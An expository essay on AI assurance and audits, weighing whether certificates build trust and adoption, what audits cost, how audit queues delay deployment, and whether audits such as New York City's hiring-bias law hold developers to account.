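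Suppose a buyer is considering 100 AI systems, of which 70 are safe and 30 are unsafe, and can't tell which are which. Each safe system would earn the buyer 10, and each unsafe one would lose 30. Deploying all of them would earn 700 from the safe systems and lose 900 on the unsafe ones, an average loss of 2 per system. A sensible buyer therefore deploys none of them and misses out on the 70 safe ones.

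| Unsafe systems | Test | Systems that pass | Average value | Number deployed | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | None | – | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 of 100 | Strict: passes 90% of safe and 20% of unsafe systems | 63 safe, 6 unsafe | About +6.5 | 69 | 450 |
| 30 of 100 | Lax: passes 90% of safe and 80% of unsafe systems | 63 safe, 24 unsafe | About −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 of 100 | None | – | +6 | 100 | 600 |
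| 10 of 100 | Strict and compulsory | 81 safe, 2 unsafe | About +9 | 83 | 750 |

Buyers break even when a quarter of the systems are unsafe, because one failure cancels the earnings from three successes. The strict test reduces the unsafe share from 30 per cent to about 9 per cent, so buyers start deploying. The lax test reduces it only to about 28 per cent, so a lax certificate carries some information but not enough to change buyers' decisions.

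If only 10 of the 100 systems are unsafe, buyers would deploy all of them without a test. Requiring a strict test then raises the total value by 150, before the cost of the audits, but reduces the number of systems in use by 17. The same audit that speeds deployment when buyers distrust the systems can therefore slow it when they would have deployed them anyway.

Real buyers are less consistent than these imaginary ones. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to rely on AI systems whose quality they could not see. As they learned, their use of AI moved toward the right level, but they still used it too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Disclosing some information about quality improved the results markedly, mainly by helping people avoid bad systems. Even with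 full disclosure, people used AI less than they should have.

### Whether distrust is the main obstacle

Surveys of businesses only partly support the first claim. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey published in January 2026, businesses most often said they had not adopted AI because they saw no need for it or lacked the skills. An audit doesn't help with either problem. Fewer businesses raised ethical concerns, but those that did rated them as the most significant barrier, ahead of high costs and unclear regulation, so assurance might matter a great deal to that smaller group. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, reported in 2024 that 70 per cent of the government bodies it surveyed also described skills as a barrier to using AI.

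Distrust is more prominent in other surveys. Tech.co's *82% of Businesses Are Experiencing Barriers To Exploring AI* describes one in which 33 per cent of business leaders named data security as their biggest barrier, up from 23 per cent a year earlier, and 31 per cent mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy. The same survey found that adoption had risen by 50 per cent in the six months to March 2026, so distrust did not stop AI from spreading quickly, though it may have kept some of these companies from using it more deeply.

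Employees can also slow the adoption of a system their company has already bought. *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that nearly half of the American workers who weren't using AI had ethical objections or worried about privacy and security. A security audit could reassure workers who fear a data leak, but it would do little for those who object to AI on principle or who told Gallup they feared being replaced.

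Too much trust in AI may be a more common problem than too little. In a survey of 2,375 people by the research firm IDC, supported by the software company SAS, 46 per cent of organisations reported a gap between their confidence in AI and its actual reliability (Campus Technology, *AI Adoption Rising, but Trust Gap Limits Impact*, 2025). Under-using reliable systems was the less common side of that gap (THE Journal, *AI Adoption Rising, but Trust Gap Limits Impact*, 2025). If so, accurate audits would more often give organisations reason to rely on AI less.

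Sellers of assurance disagree about how much AI adoption depends on it. The American and Canadian accountants' bodies, whose members would provide AI assurance, expect demand for it to grow, according to Accounting Today. But KPMG's head of AI and data labs treated adoption as already settled when arguing for certificates. When the firm announced its AIUC-1 certificate, the executive said the challenge was "no longer whether AI agents will be adopted" but how organisations could show that the agents behave as intended.

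All these surveys record what people say is stopping them, which may differ from what they would do if an auditor removed the obstacle. A company that worries about data security may need a more secure product rather than a certificate for the one it has. Distrust probably matters most where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, as in a hospital or a bank. General business surveys are a poor way to measure it there.

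### When the worse sellers get the certificate

Website trust seals give reason for caution about the second claim. In the late 1990s, many websites began to display seals from private "trust authorities" to assure visitors that their personal data would be handled properly. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust. For about half a million of the most popular websites, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

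Edelman found that 5.4 per cent of sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known authority, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without one. The difference remained when he allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or email forms, which had more ways to fail. Adverse selection is a likelier explanation than the seal making sites worse, because operators with something to hide had more to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied largely on what operators said about their own sites, and they paid its fees. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

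TRUSTe's seal also seems to have become less reliable as it spread. None of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006. Edelman judged all the sites by their later conduct because he had no record of how they behaved in earlier years. He suggests that the honest companies that joined first gave the seal a good reputation, and that worse companies then took advantage of it while users were slow to notice.

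TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Those figures are compatible with Edelman's, since a certifier can reject some applicants and still accept too many bad ones. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor did not test what TRUSTe certified. For example, a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, which is also how many people read AI certificates. He sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, whose data he used.

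The Better Business Bureau's online privacy seal was stricter than TRUSTe's and did better. A site had to belong to a local branch of the Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of the 287 sites with the seal, about 1 per cent, were untrustworthy, though the number is too small to rule out chance. But the checks were slow, applicants had to queue, and the Bureau later closed the programme to new applicants. About three times as many sites in Edelman's sample had TRUSTe's weak seal.

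Nobody seems to have run a similar comparison of AI systems with and without certificates, which would be the most direct test of the second claim. A certifier could help by publishing the failure rates of the products it has passed. Until someone runs that comparison, the copied SOC 2 reports are a reason to suspect that some AI vendors with certificates are no safer than those without.

### How people respond to AI labels

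A certificate can change people's behaviour even if it is worthless, so the third claim needs its own evidence. Early results were encouraging. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to rate AI systems in imaginary situations before and after telling them that the systems had earned a label based on an audit. In high-stakes situations such as medical diagnosis, average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100, and willingness to use the system from 53 to 61. For hiring, willingness rose from 36 to 64, though only 66 people rated that case.

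The same people gave both sets of ratings, and some of them may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. There was no comparison group. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, though it had no part in the design or analysis.

Three later experiments avoided the main weakness by showing the label to only some participants. The largest, *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), used a sample of 846 people chosen to resemble the British population in age, sex and ethnicity. On a seven-point scale, people's intention to use an AI system averaged 4.04 with a label and 3.40 without one. The effect was about the same for systems that screened job applications as for systems that recommended music.

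The label also lowered ratings of a second system that never had one. Participants who had seen a label on the first system rated the second 3.03 on average, compared with 3.32 among those who saw no labels. Some of the label's benefit to one vendor may therefore come at the expense of vendors who have not had an audit, including good ones. The experiment may exaggerate this effect, because it told participants that the second system had no certificate, which a real vendor is unlikely to advertise.

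Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI, except among those who trusted the issuing institution. That fits with Scharowski's survey, in which 86 per cent wanted a government or a non-governmental organisation to award labels and only 5 per cent wanted a company to.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) measured how much money people would let an AI adviser invest, as well as how much they trusted it. The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and choose how much of it to hand over. Some were given no information about the adviser's quality. Others were told that it had a certificate from TÜV, the testing organisation Germans know from car inspections, or a mathematical proof that it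 worked correctly. The average investment was about €51,700 with no information, €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, differences small enough to be due to chance. Trust did not rise either. When the researchers later told participants whether the adviser had made or lost money, this affected trust much more than the certificate had.

Differences in wording may best explain why labels worked in some studies and failed in others. De Almeida's participants read that experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told theirs that the certificate covered standards and processes, and that it did not ensure the AI adviser worked correctly. That description is accurate for many real certificates, but it may be why the label had no effect. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses another theory, that labels matter most for systems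 people are unsure about, and less for systems they already trust or reject. But people gave the uncertified adviser a middling 3.2 out of 5 for trust, so a label should have had room to help.

In all these experiments, the AI systems were imaginary and nobody risked their own money. De Almeida's label was also fictional, with no audit behind it, so an equally attractive label from a careless certifier would presumably have raised trust just as much. The experiments support the claim that some people respond to certificates, but not that they respond more to those from careful certifiers.

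### Certified firms and their sales

Companies that buy from other companies have more at stake than people in an online survey, and they have decades of experience with certificates. ISO 9001 is a general quality management standard. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers a company's management system, not its products.

A 2006 study by Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed American factories over eleven years and found that they grew faster after earning a certificate under the ISO 9000 family of standards. Improvements in their operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble finding out about suppliers for themselves. Signalling theory predicts this, since a certificate should be more valuable when buyers have less information of their own.

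*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. It found that the adopters were far less likely to go out of business and that, among the companies that survived, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters.

Both studies are observational. A company that expects to grow, or that has unusually good managers, may be more likely to seek a certificate, and matching can't fully correct for this. Some large buyers also require ISO 9001, so a supplier may gain sales by meeting a condition rather than by convincing anyone of its quality. Even if the certificate caused the growth, much of that growth may have been business taken from uncertified competitors. Growth at certified AI vendors would likewise be weak evidence that AI as a whole was spreading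 faster.

Still, these are the best studies of what real buyers do, and they favour the third claim. Their relevance to AI depends on whether buyers can learn as much about an AI system from a management certificate as they can about a factory. Unlike a factory, which can make the same part for years, an AI vendor may release a very different model every few months, even if its routines are good.

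### Insurers

An insurer has more reason than most buyers to care whether a certificate is accurate, because it pays when the certificate is wrong. In the example with 30 unsafe systems, an insurer that covered every loss would need to charge 9 per system to break even. The average system earns only 7 before losses, so insurance alone would not make deployment worthwhile. For systems that passed the strict test, the break-even premium would be about 2.6, which buyers could afford.

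If insurers can't tell good AI systems from bad ones, they may refuse to cover any. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business that finds such an exclusion in its policy has a new reason to hesitate before deploying a chatbot, or to look for separate cover.

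Some companies sell that cover together with an assessment. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform badly, and it assesses each tool before insuring it. AIUC both certifies and insures agents, which creates a conflict of interest but could also improve the checks. Unlike a certifier that only collects fees, one that has to pay claims loses money when it passes a dangerous agent. The benefit depends on how much of the risk the certifier keeps rather than passing on to other insurers.

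The exclusions are good evidence that insurers worry about AI, but not that certificates would persuade them to cover it again. For that, insurers would need claims data showing that certified systems fail less often, and AI insurance is too new to have produced much. Insurers may also find a cheaper check than a certificate. Around 2021, many cyber insurers began to require customers to use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password. Insurers could ask about this on a form, without an audit of the whole company.

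### Public buyers and regulators

Governments can make a certificate valuable by refusing to buy products that lack one. US federal agencies generally require cloud services to pass FedRAMP, a security authorisation programme that normally relies on outside assessors. Once a service has passed, other agencies can reuse the assessment instead of starting again. In August 2025 the programme began giving priority to AI chatbots for federal workers. South Korea requires public bodies to give priority to verified high-impact AI, which could have a similar effect.

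Reusing one FedRAMP assessment can save time, especially for a small agency with no security experts. But vendors need FedRAMP because the government requires it, so its wide use is not evidence that buyers would otherwise have distrusted their products. FedRAMP also checks only the security of a cloud service, so a chatbot could pass and still give a benefits office wrong answers about who qualifies.

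Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has sought outside audits voluntarily. In November 2025 it announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited two parts of its safety programme: its work with police and firefighters, and its remote assistance, in which staff advise a car when its software can't handle a situation. Both are sensible to check, because a city may worry as much about a taxi blocking a fire engine as about how well it drives.

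Waymo's expansion can't be credited to these audits, however. It had already opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and in August 2023 California had allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. The audits may have helped win over cities it entered later, but Waymo was also publishing crash data and could point to years of driving. Waymo commissioned and announced the audits itself, and they did not cover its whole driving system.

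Its former rival Cruise offers clearer evidence that regulators' decisions depend on whether they trust a company. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting information about the safety of its cars. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. An independent audit might have made Cruise's account more believable, though it would not have undone the crash.

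### Who would pay for the gain

The fourth claim depends on how many unsafe systems there are and how well the test works. With 30 unsafe systems, the strict test adds 450 in value, so testing all 100 is worthwhile if each audit costs less than 4.5. With only 10 unsafe systems, that limit falls to 1.5. The lax test is not worth paying for at any price.

Ordinary users may be willing to pay some of the cost of assurance. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), 610 people used a simulated online shop with an AI that personalised offers but might leak their data to a pricing algorithm. Afterwards they said what they would pay for a label showing whether future AI systems had data security problems, under rules that gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. On average they offered slightly more than the label was worth in theory. This suggests that a vendor might recover the cost of an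 audit through higher prices. But the label in the experiment was never wrong. People may pay less for one that passes a fifth of unsafe systems, or they may pay too much if they can't tell that it is less reliable.

The value of an audit to the buyer also depends on who bears the loss when a system fails. The calculations above assume that the buyer bears the whole loss of 30. If someone else bears it, every system looks profitable to the buyer, who will deploy all 100 and have no reason to pay for a test. A biased CV-screening tool, for example, mostly harms the applicants it wrongly rejects, and the employer may never learn who they were. The employer might pay for a security audit that protects its own data, but it has much less reason to pay for a bias audit unless a law or the threat of a lawsuit makes it bear the applicants' loss.

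## How assurance slows deployment

A required audit can keep even a sound product off the market. Suppose a start-up has built an AI system that reads chest scans and wants to sell it to hospitals in the EU, where a notified body must assess it first. The start-up has to pay the assessor's fee and prepare the documents and tests, and it may then have to wait for an assessor to become free. If the requirements are unclear, it may prepare the wrong evidence and have to start again.

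Fees and preparation mostly affect whether a product is worth launching, while queues and uncertainty mostly affect when it launches. Preparation costs fall with practice, but fees may fall less. Publishing clear criteria reduces uncertainty. Even with experience, queues shrink only if assessors can complete work faster than new requests arrive.

### Fees and preparation

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that auditing a frontier developer could cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. Automation could reduce the fees, but auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the risks grow, which could cancel out the saving.

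The notified body's fee is often only about half of the direct cost. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) asked manufacturers what their EU certificates had cost. For a first product certificate, the median total was €100,000 and the median fee was €50,000, though only 46 companies answered.

Most providers of high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act will assess their own systems, so almost all of their costs will come from preparation. The best-known estimates come from a study by the think tank CEPS and two partners for the European Commission. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a company with no quality management system might spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and €71,400 a year maintaining it. Compliance would cost less for later products because they could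 use the same system.

CEPS published that explanation to rebut a much larger figure. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. CEPS thinks he took its highest estimate, an extra cost of 17 per cent, and applied it to all AI spending. Its own study assumed that only 10 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk, and that the full 17 per cent would apply only to companies that met none of the requirements already. Counting only the high-risk 10 per cent reduces €31 billion to about €3 billion.

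Mueller also estimated that a business with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, a figure that the Commission rejected, according to Tech Monitor. But CEPS's highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance comes to almost the same amount. The two sides roughly agree on the cost for a company without a quality management system, but disagree about how many companies lack one. Commission staff said most companies making AI already had these systems, while Mueller said the debate depended on how many AI systems would count as high-risk, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

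CEPS is right about the €31 billion, but its 10 per cent figure may be too low for start-ups. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified 628 German AI start-ups by their riskiest use of AI and found a high-risk share well above the Commission's original assumption. Because a single high-risk use puts a start-up in the high-risk group, the share of high-risk systems would be lower than the share of high-risk companies.

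The newest figures come from the technology industry's lobby group DIGITALEUROPE. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, its director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), puts the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. The €600,000 seems to include €300,000 in annual operating costs, so calling all of it initial is misleading.

The table compares these estimates with the revenue of a small developer and a large one, using an assumed $5 million a year for the top two audit levels.

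| Cost | Source | Amount | Share of 10 million in revenue | Share of 10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 audit | Brundage and colleagues | $300,000–600,000 | 3–6% | 0.003–0.006% |
| AAL-2 audit | Brundage and colleagues | $1 million or more | 10% or more | 0.01% or more |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, per year | Brundage and colleagues | Several million dollars | About 50% | About 0.05% |
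| New quality management system | CEPS | €193,000–330,000 | 2–3% | 0.002–0.003% |
| Maintaining that system, per year | CEPS | €71,400 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| One high-risk product, small company | Mueller | Up to €400,000 | Up to 4% | Up to 0.004% |
| Initial AI Act compliance | Bonefeld-Dahl | €320,000–600,000 | 3–6% | 0.003–0.006% |

Each of these costs would be negligible for the large developer, but some could use up a small company's profit for the year. Revenue is a poor guide to what a well-funded start-up can afford, however, because one that earns little but has billions to spend on AI could easily pay for an AAL-2 audit.

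### How a queue builds

Even a rich developer may have to wait for an auditor. Suppose ten auditors can each complete four audits a year, and developers request 60 a year. The backlog grows by 20 audits a year, so after two years 40 requests are waiting, and a developer that joins the queue will wait a year for its audit to start. If nothing changes, the wait grows by six months every year.

Five more auditors would stop the queue from growing but would not clear it. Clearing it in two years would take 20 auditors, after which five of them would have too little to do. An audit firm that expects this may decide not to hire them. Faster audits would also help. If software had let each of the original ten auditors do six audits a year instead of four, no queue would have formed.

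Certificates that expire quickly make the queue much longer. If each one lasted a year, the 40 systems audited in the first year would come back in the second, along with 60 new ones. After two years the backlog would be 80 systems, and the wait for an audit would be two years.

### Europe's medical-device certificates

The EU's experience with medical devices shows how assurance can slow deployment. A 2017 regulation, which began to apply in May 2021, tightened the rules and required many products already on sale to go through approval again. The number of notified bodies that could certify devices under the regulation rose from 18 in 2020 to 52 in 2025, according to *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association.

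The Austrian National Public Health Institute found that, by the end of February 2026, manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications and notified bodies had issued 18,010 certificates. The difference of almost 15,000 is not a backlog, because the applications include 9,724 for changes to existing certificates and some that notified bodies refused, and one application can lead to several certificates.

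Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, report a median wait of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate. Signing a contract with a notified body usually takes less than two months, so most of the wait comes afterwards.

GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* attributes 58 per cent of certification time to manufacturers and 42 per cent to notified bodies. In February 2026, 38 of the 52 notified bodies said that no more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Manufacturers seem to have improved with practice. In 2021, 57 per cent of the notified bodies that Team-NB surveyed said that fewer than a quarter of submissions were complete, but by 2025 only 23 per cent said so.

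Better paperwork has not clearly shortened the wait. In February 2025, 36 per cent of notified bodies typically issued a new quality-system certificate within 6 to 12 months of signing the contract. A year later, 30 per cent did. Notified bodies also reduced their assessment staff in 2025, by 8 per cent for employees and 21 per cent for subcontractors. The number of employees had not fallen in more than ten years. Team-NB does not explain the fall, but growth in applications had slowed, and notified bodies may not want to keep staff for a temporary rush of re-approvals.

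Some manufacturers withdrew devices rather than have them approved again. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey of 152 manufacturers, 73 had stopped supplying at least one device to the EU since 2021. Of these, 46 said the revenue did not justify the cost of reapproval, 37 mentioned low sales, and only one mentioned recalls or safety concerns. Some of the losses were probably small, since 16 manufacturers were replacing devices with newer ones and 14 had devices at the end of their life. The survey was also voluntary, and companies with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Still, RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate survey for the Commission, in which 57 per cent of respondents had reduced their range of devices.

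Manufacturers also began to launch new products outside the EU first. In a 2024 industry survey, the number choosing the EU for their first launch had fallen by 33 per cent among large companies and 19 per cent among smaller ones, according to Citeline's *Study: How Cost And Timeline Uncertainty Plague Medtech In The EU*.

It is hard to say how much of this the regulation caused, because it applied to the whole EU at once and left no comparison group. The EU's response suggests it considers the delays a problem. From 25 February 2027, notified bodies will have binding time limits for each stage of an assessment and must publish how long their assessments take and what they cost.

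The AI Act should create a shorter queue than this one, because it exempts most high-risk systems already on sale unless their design changes significantly. But almost a third of the medical-device applications were for changes to existing certificates, and developers change AI systems far more often than manufacturers change hip implants. A strict rule on re-assessment could soon make the queue grow again.

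### The cost of going first

American medical devices offer a cleaner test of uncertainty, because companies entered the same market under the same regulator at different times. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first high-risk device of each kind with the devices that followed it. Approval took 34 per cent longer for the first device, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for a follower.

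Stern put the cost of the delay at more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new device to market. That is about $6.7 million on top of an average of $94 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*. Smaller companies made 14 per cent of the follow-on devices but only 7 per cent of the truly new ones. The delay may have discouraged them from going first, though they may also have lacked the money for the research.

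Stern found that approval times depended more on procedure than on the novelty of the technology, which made little difference. An early version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, which covers approvals from 1977 to 2007, found that later applicants' approval times fell by about 40 per cent once the regulator had set out what an application should contain. Written guidance therefore helps applicants more than waiting for someone else to go first does.

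This is encouraging for AI, because a regulator can publish guidance faster than it can train assessors. But companies need the guidance early enough to use it. *Making digital regulation work* describes interviews with 23 European AI providers, which found that most organisations, especially smaller ones, would have too little time to apply the AI Act's standards once they were ready. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly for that reason. Guidance also goes out of date. Criteria written for chatbots may not cover what the maker of an AI agent must prove, which would make that company a pioneer too.

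Relaxing the rules can also speed up innovation. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied cases in which the United States deregulated some types of medical device but not others. In the deregulated types, companies produced more and better new technology, more companies entered the market, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. The gains in technology were largest among smaller companies and those with less experience of regulation. This is good evidence that approval costs hold back useful products. But the regulator had chosen device types that had been in use for years, so the result may not apply to a new kind of AI.

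### Audits and model releases

In 2026 the leading AI developers have released new models every few months, while an AAL-2 audit takes months. If certifying an AI model took as long as certifying a medical device in Europe, a developer that released a model every four months would have about five newer ones ready by the time the first got its certificate.

A short audit slows deployment much less. If the same developer let auditors examine each model for six weeks before release, it would still release three models a year, each six weeks late. The delays would not build up, because the developer could work on the next model during the audit. But if each audit took six months and only one team could do it, the team would audit two models a year while the developer produced three, and a queue would form. A yearly audit of the whole company, like the one in Illinois, need not delay any release,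 but the company will release and retire some models between audits.

A law can prevent the queue by setting a deadline for the assessor. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator would not be able to block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed the deadline. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a requirement would be only as strong as the evaluator's capacity. If five developers each released three models a year and the government could finish only ten evaluations, no developer would wait past the deadline, but five models a year would be released without a completed evaluation.

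Khan, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology, also doubts that private auditors are the quickest solution. Because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of assessors. She warns that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to join the frontier. The effect would depend on where the law set its threshold and who paid for the assessments.

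### When an audit saves time

Comparing an audited product with one that nobody checks exaggerates the delay from auditing, because customers often do their own checks. Suppose 20 hospitals each want to spend six weeks examining the scan-reading system, and the start-up's only team can deal with one hospital at a time. The last hospital would finish after 120 weeks. If a shared audit took 15 weeks and each hospital then needed a week to read the report, the last would finish after 35 weeks, even if the team still dealt with one hospital at a time.

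This arrangement would delay the first two hospitals, which would have finished within 12 weeks without the audit. The saving disappears if the hospitals don't trust the report and repeat the work. FedRAMP's reusable security assessments depend on the same kind of trust.

An audit can also prevent a longer delay later. If an audit had found a fault in Cruise's cars before the 2023 accident, the company might have spent weeks on repairs instead of losing its permits. But this benefit is easy to overstate, because most products never have such an accident and an audit may miss the fault that causes one.

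### Delaying good and bad systems

A queue for audits delays useful and harmful systems alike. Suppose one AI system for reading scans would help hospitals find ten cancers a month that doctors now miss, while another would lead doctors to miss ten a month that they now find. A 20-month wait would result in 200 late or missed diagnoses in the first case and prevent 200 in the second.

The audit's result matters more than the wait. If the audit stops the harmful system or gets it fixed, patients benefit for as long as hospitals would have used the harmful version, while the harm from delaying the useful system ends after 20 months. If a lax auditor passes both systems, the wait only postpones the damage. Cutting the queue from 20 months to two would keep nearly all the benefit of a good audit and remove most of the harm from delay.

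The medical-device surveys count withdrawn products and months of waiting, but not the patients who avoided a bad device. Azamatov and colleagues find that the evidence is weakest on how the rules have affected healthcare systems. Only one manufacturer mentioned safety, but this does not settle whether the rules kept bad devices from patients, because a company that could not afford to prove its device safe would probably have described the problem as cost.

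Bonefeld-Dahl describes an AI project that shows how hard it can be to tell in advance whether a system will be useful or harmful. Animals kept setting off the safety barriers at a factory and shutting down production at night. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, looked at what the AI Act would require, and abandoned the project. Bonefeld-Dahl presents this as a useful product lost to paperwork, and it may have been. But a camera that mistook a worker for an animal could have left a dangerous machine running, and without a test nobody knows how often it would have made that mistake.

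## Whether audits hold developers to account

Supporters of audits also expect them to make developers answer for what their systems do. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly enough to test, whereas the term is often used loosely to mean good conduct. Under this definition, an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

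Suppose an auditor finds that the CV-screening tool selects 50 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female ones. If the vendor can ignore the report, nobody has held it to account. Someone must be able to ask the vendor why the gap exists, decide whether the answer is good enough and, if it isn't, fine the vendor, stop buying from it or at least embarrass it. The auditor supplies the information and may compare it with agreed criteria, but the other steps usually need someone with more power over the vendor.

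Bovens argues that being held to account differs from merely providing information because it can lead to consequences. These may be informal, such as bad publicity, and the body hearing the account need not impose them itself. Many public audit offices can expose waste but can't order anyone to stop it, so they rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Publishing information isn't enough, because no particular body has to examine it. A voluntary audit can count, since an organisation may impose the duty to explain on itself, but a company faces less pressure if it can also drop that duty.

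An audit finding therefore has to pass through several steps before it has any effect:

finding → disclosure → questions → judgement → consequence

| Case | What outsiders may learn | Who can question the company | Possible consequence | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Selection rates by race and sex | A city department | Daily fines | Disclosure |
| EU audits of very large platforms | An opinion on each legal duty | The European Commission | A fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | Judgement |
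| Outside evaluations of frontier models | Published test results | Usually nobody with legal powers | Mostly publicity | Questions |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | A reasoned opinion and some of the evidence | METR, as far as its agreement with Anthropic allows | Mostly publicity | Consequence |

### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias. The employer must post the results publicly and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

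The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For the CV tool, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, anything below 0.8 is a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post this ratio, keep using the tool and still comply. Any consequence would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from an applicant who read the audit and sued under older discrimination laws.

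For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant would find. Only 18 employers, less than 5 per cent, had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice about the tool.

The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers them. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer that ranks applicants with the CV tool and has a recruiter look over the list might conclude that the recruiter is making the decision, and so post nothing. An employer that used no software, or one that was plainly breaking the law, would also post nothing. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the difficulty of telling these cases apart.

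Nearly all the audits that employers did post showed impact ratios above 0.8. This could be because the tools were fair, because some employers decided that the law did not apply to them after seeing a bad result, or because some stopped using a biased tool, which would be a success for the law. The published audits are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The city's own enforcement did little to clear this up. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". The review covered July 2023 to June 2025. City staff had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's team looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The Comptroller also criticised how the city handled complaints.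 Complaints were likely to be poor evidence anyway, because people who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Better inspections should help, but employers would still decide whether the law covered them. The city could largely fix this by requiring every large employer to file a short statement that links to an audit or explains why the employer doesn't need one. Failing to file would itself be a violation, and inspectors could check a sample of the explanations.

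### Audits of very large platforms in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company can't quietly decide that it is exempt from audit, because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that must be audited. These have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of its duties under the Act, such as reducing the risks its recommendation algorithms create.

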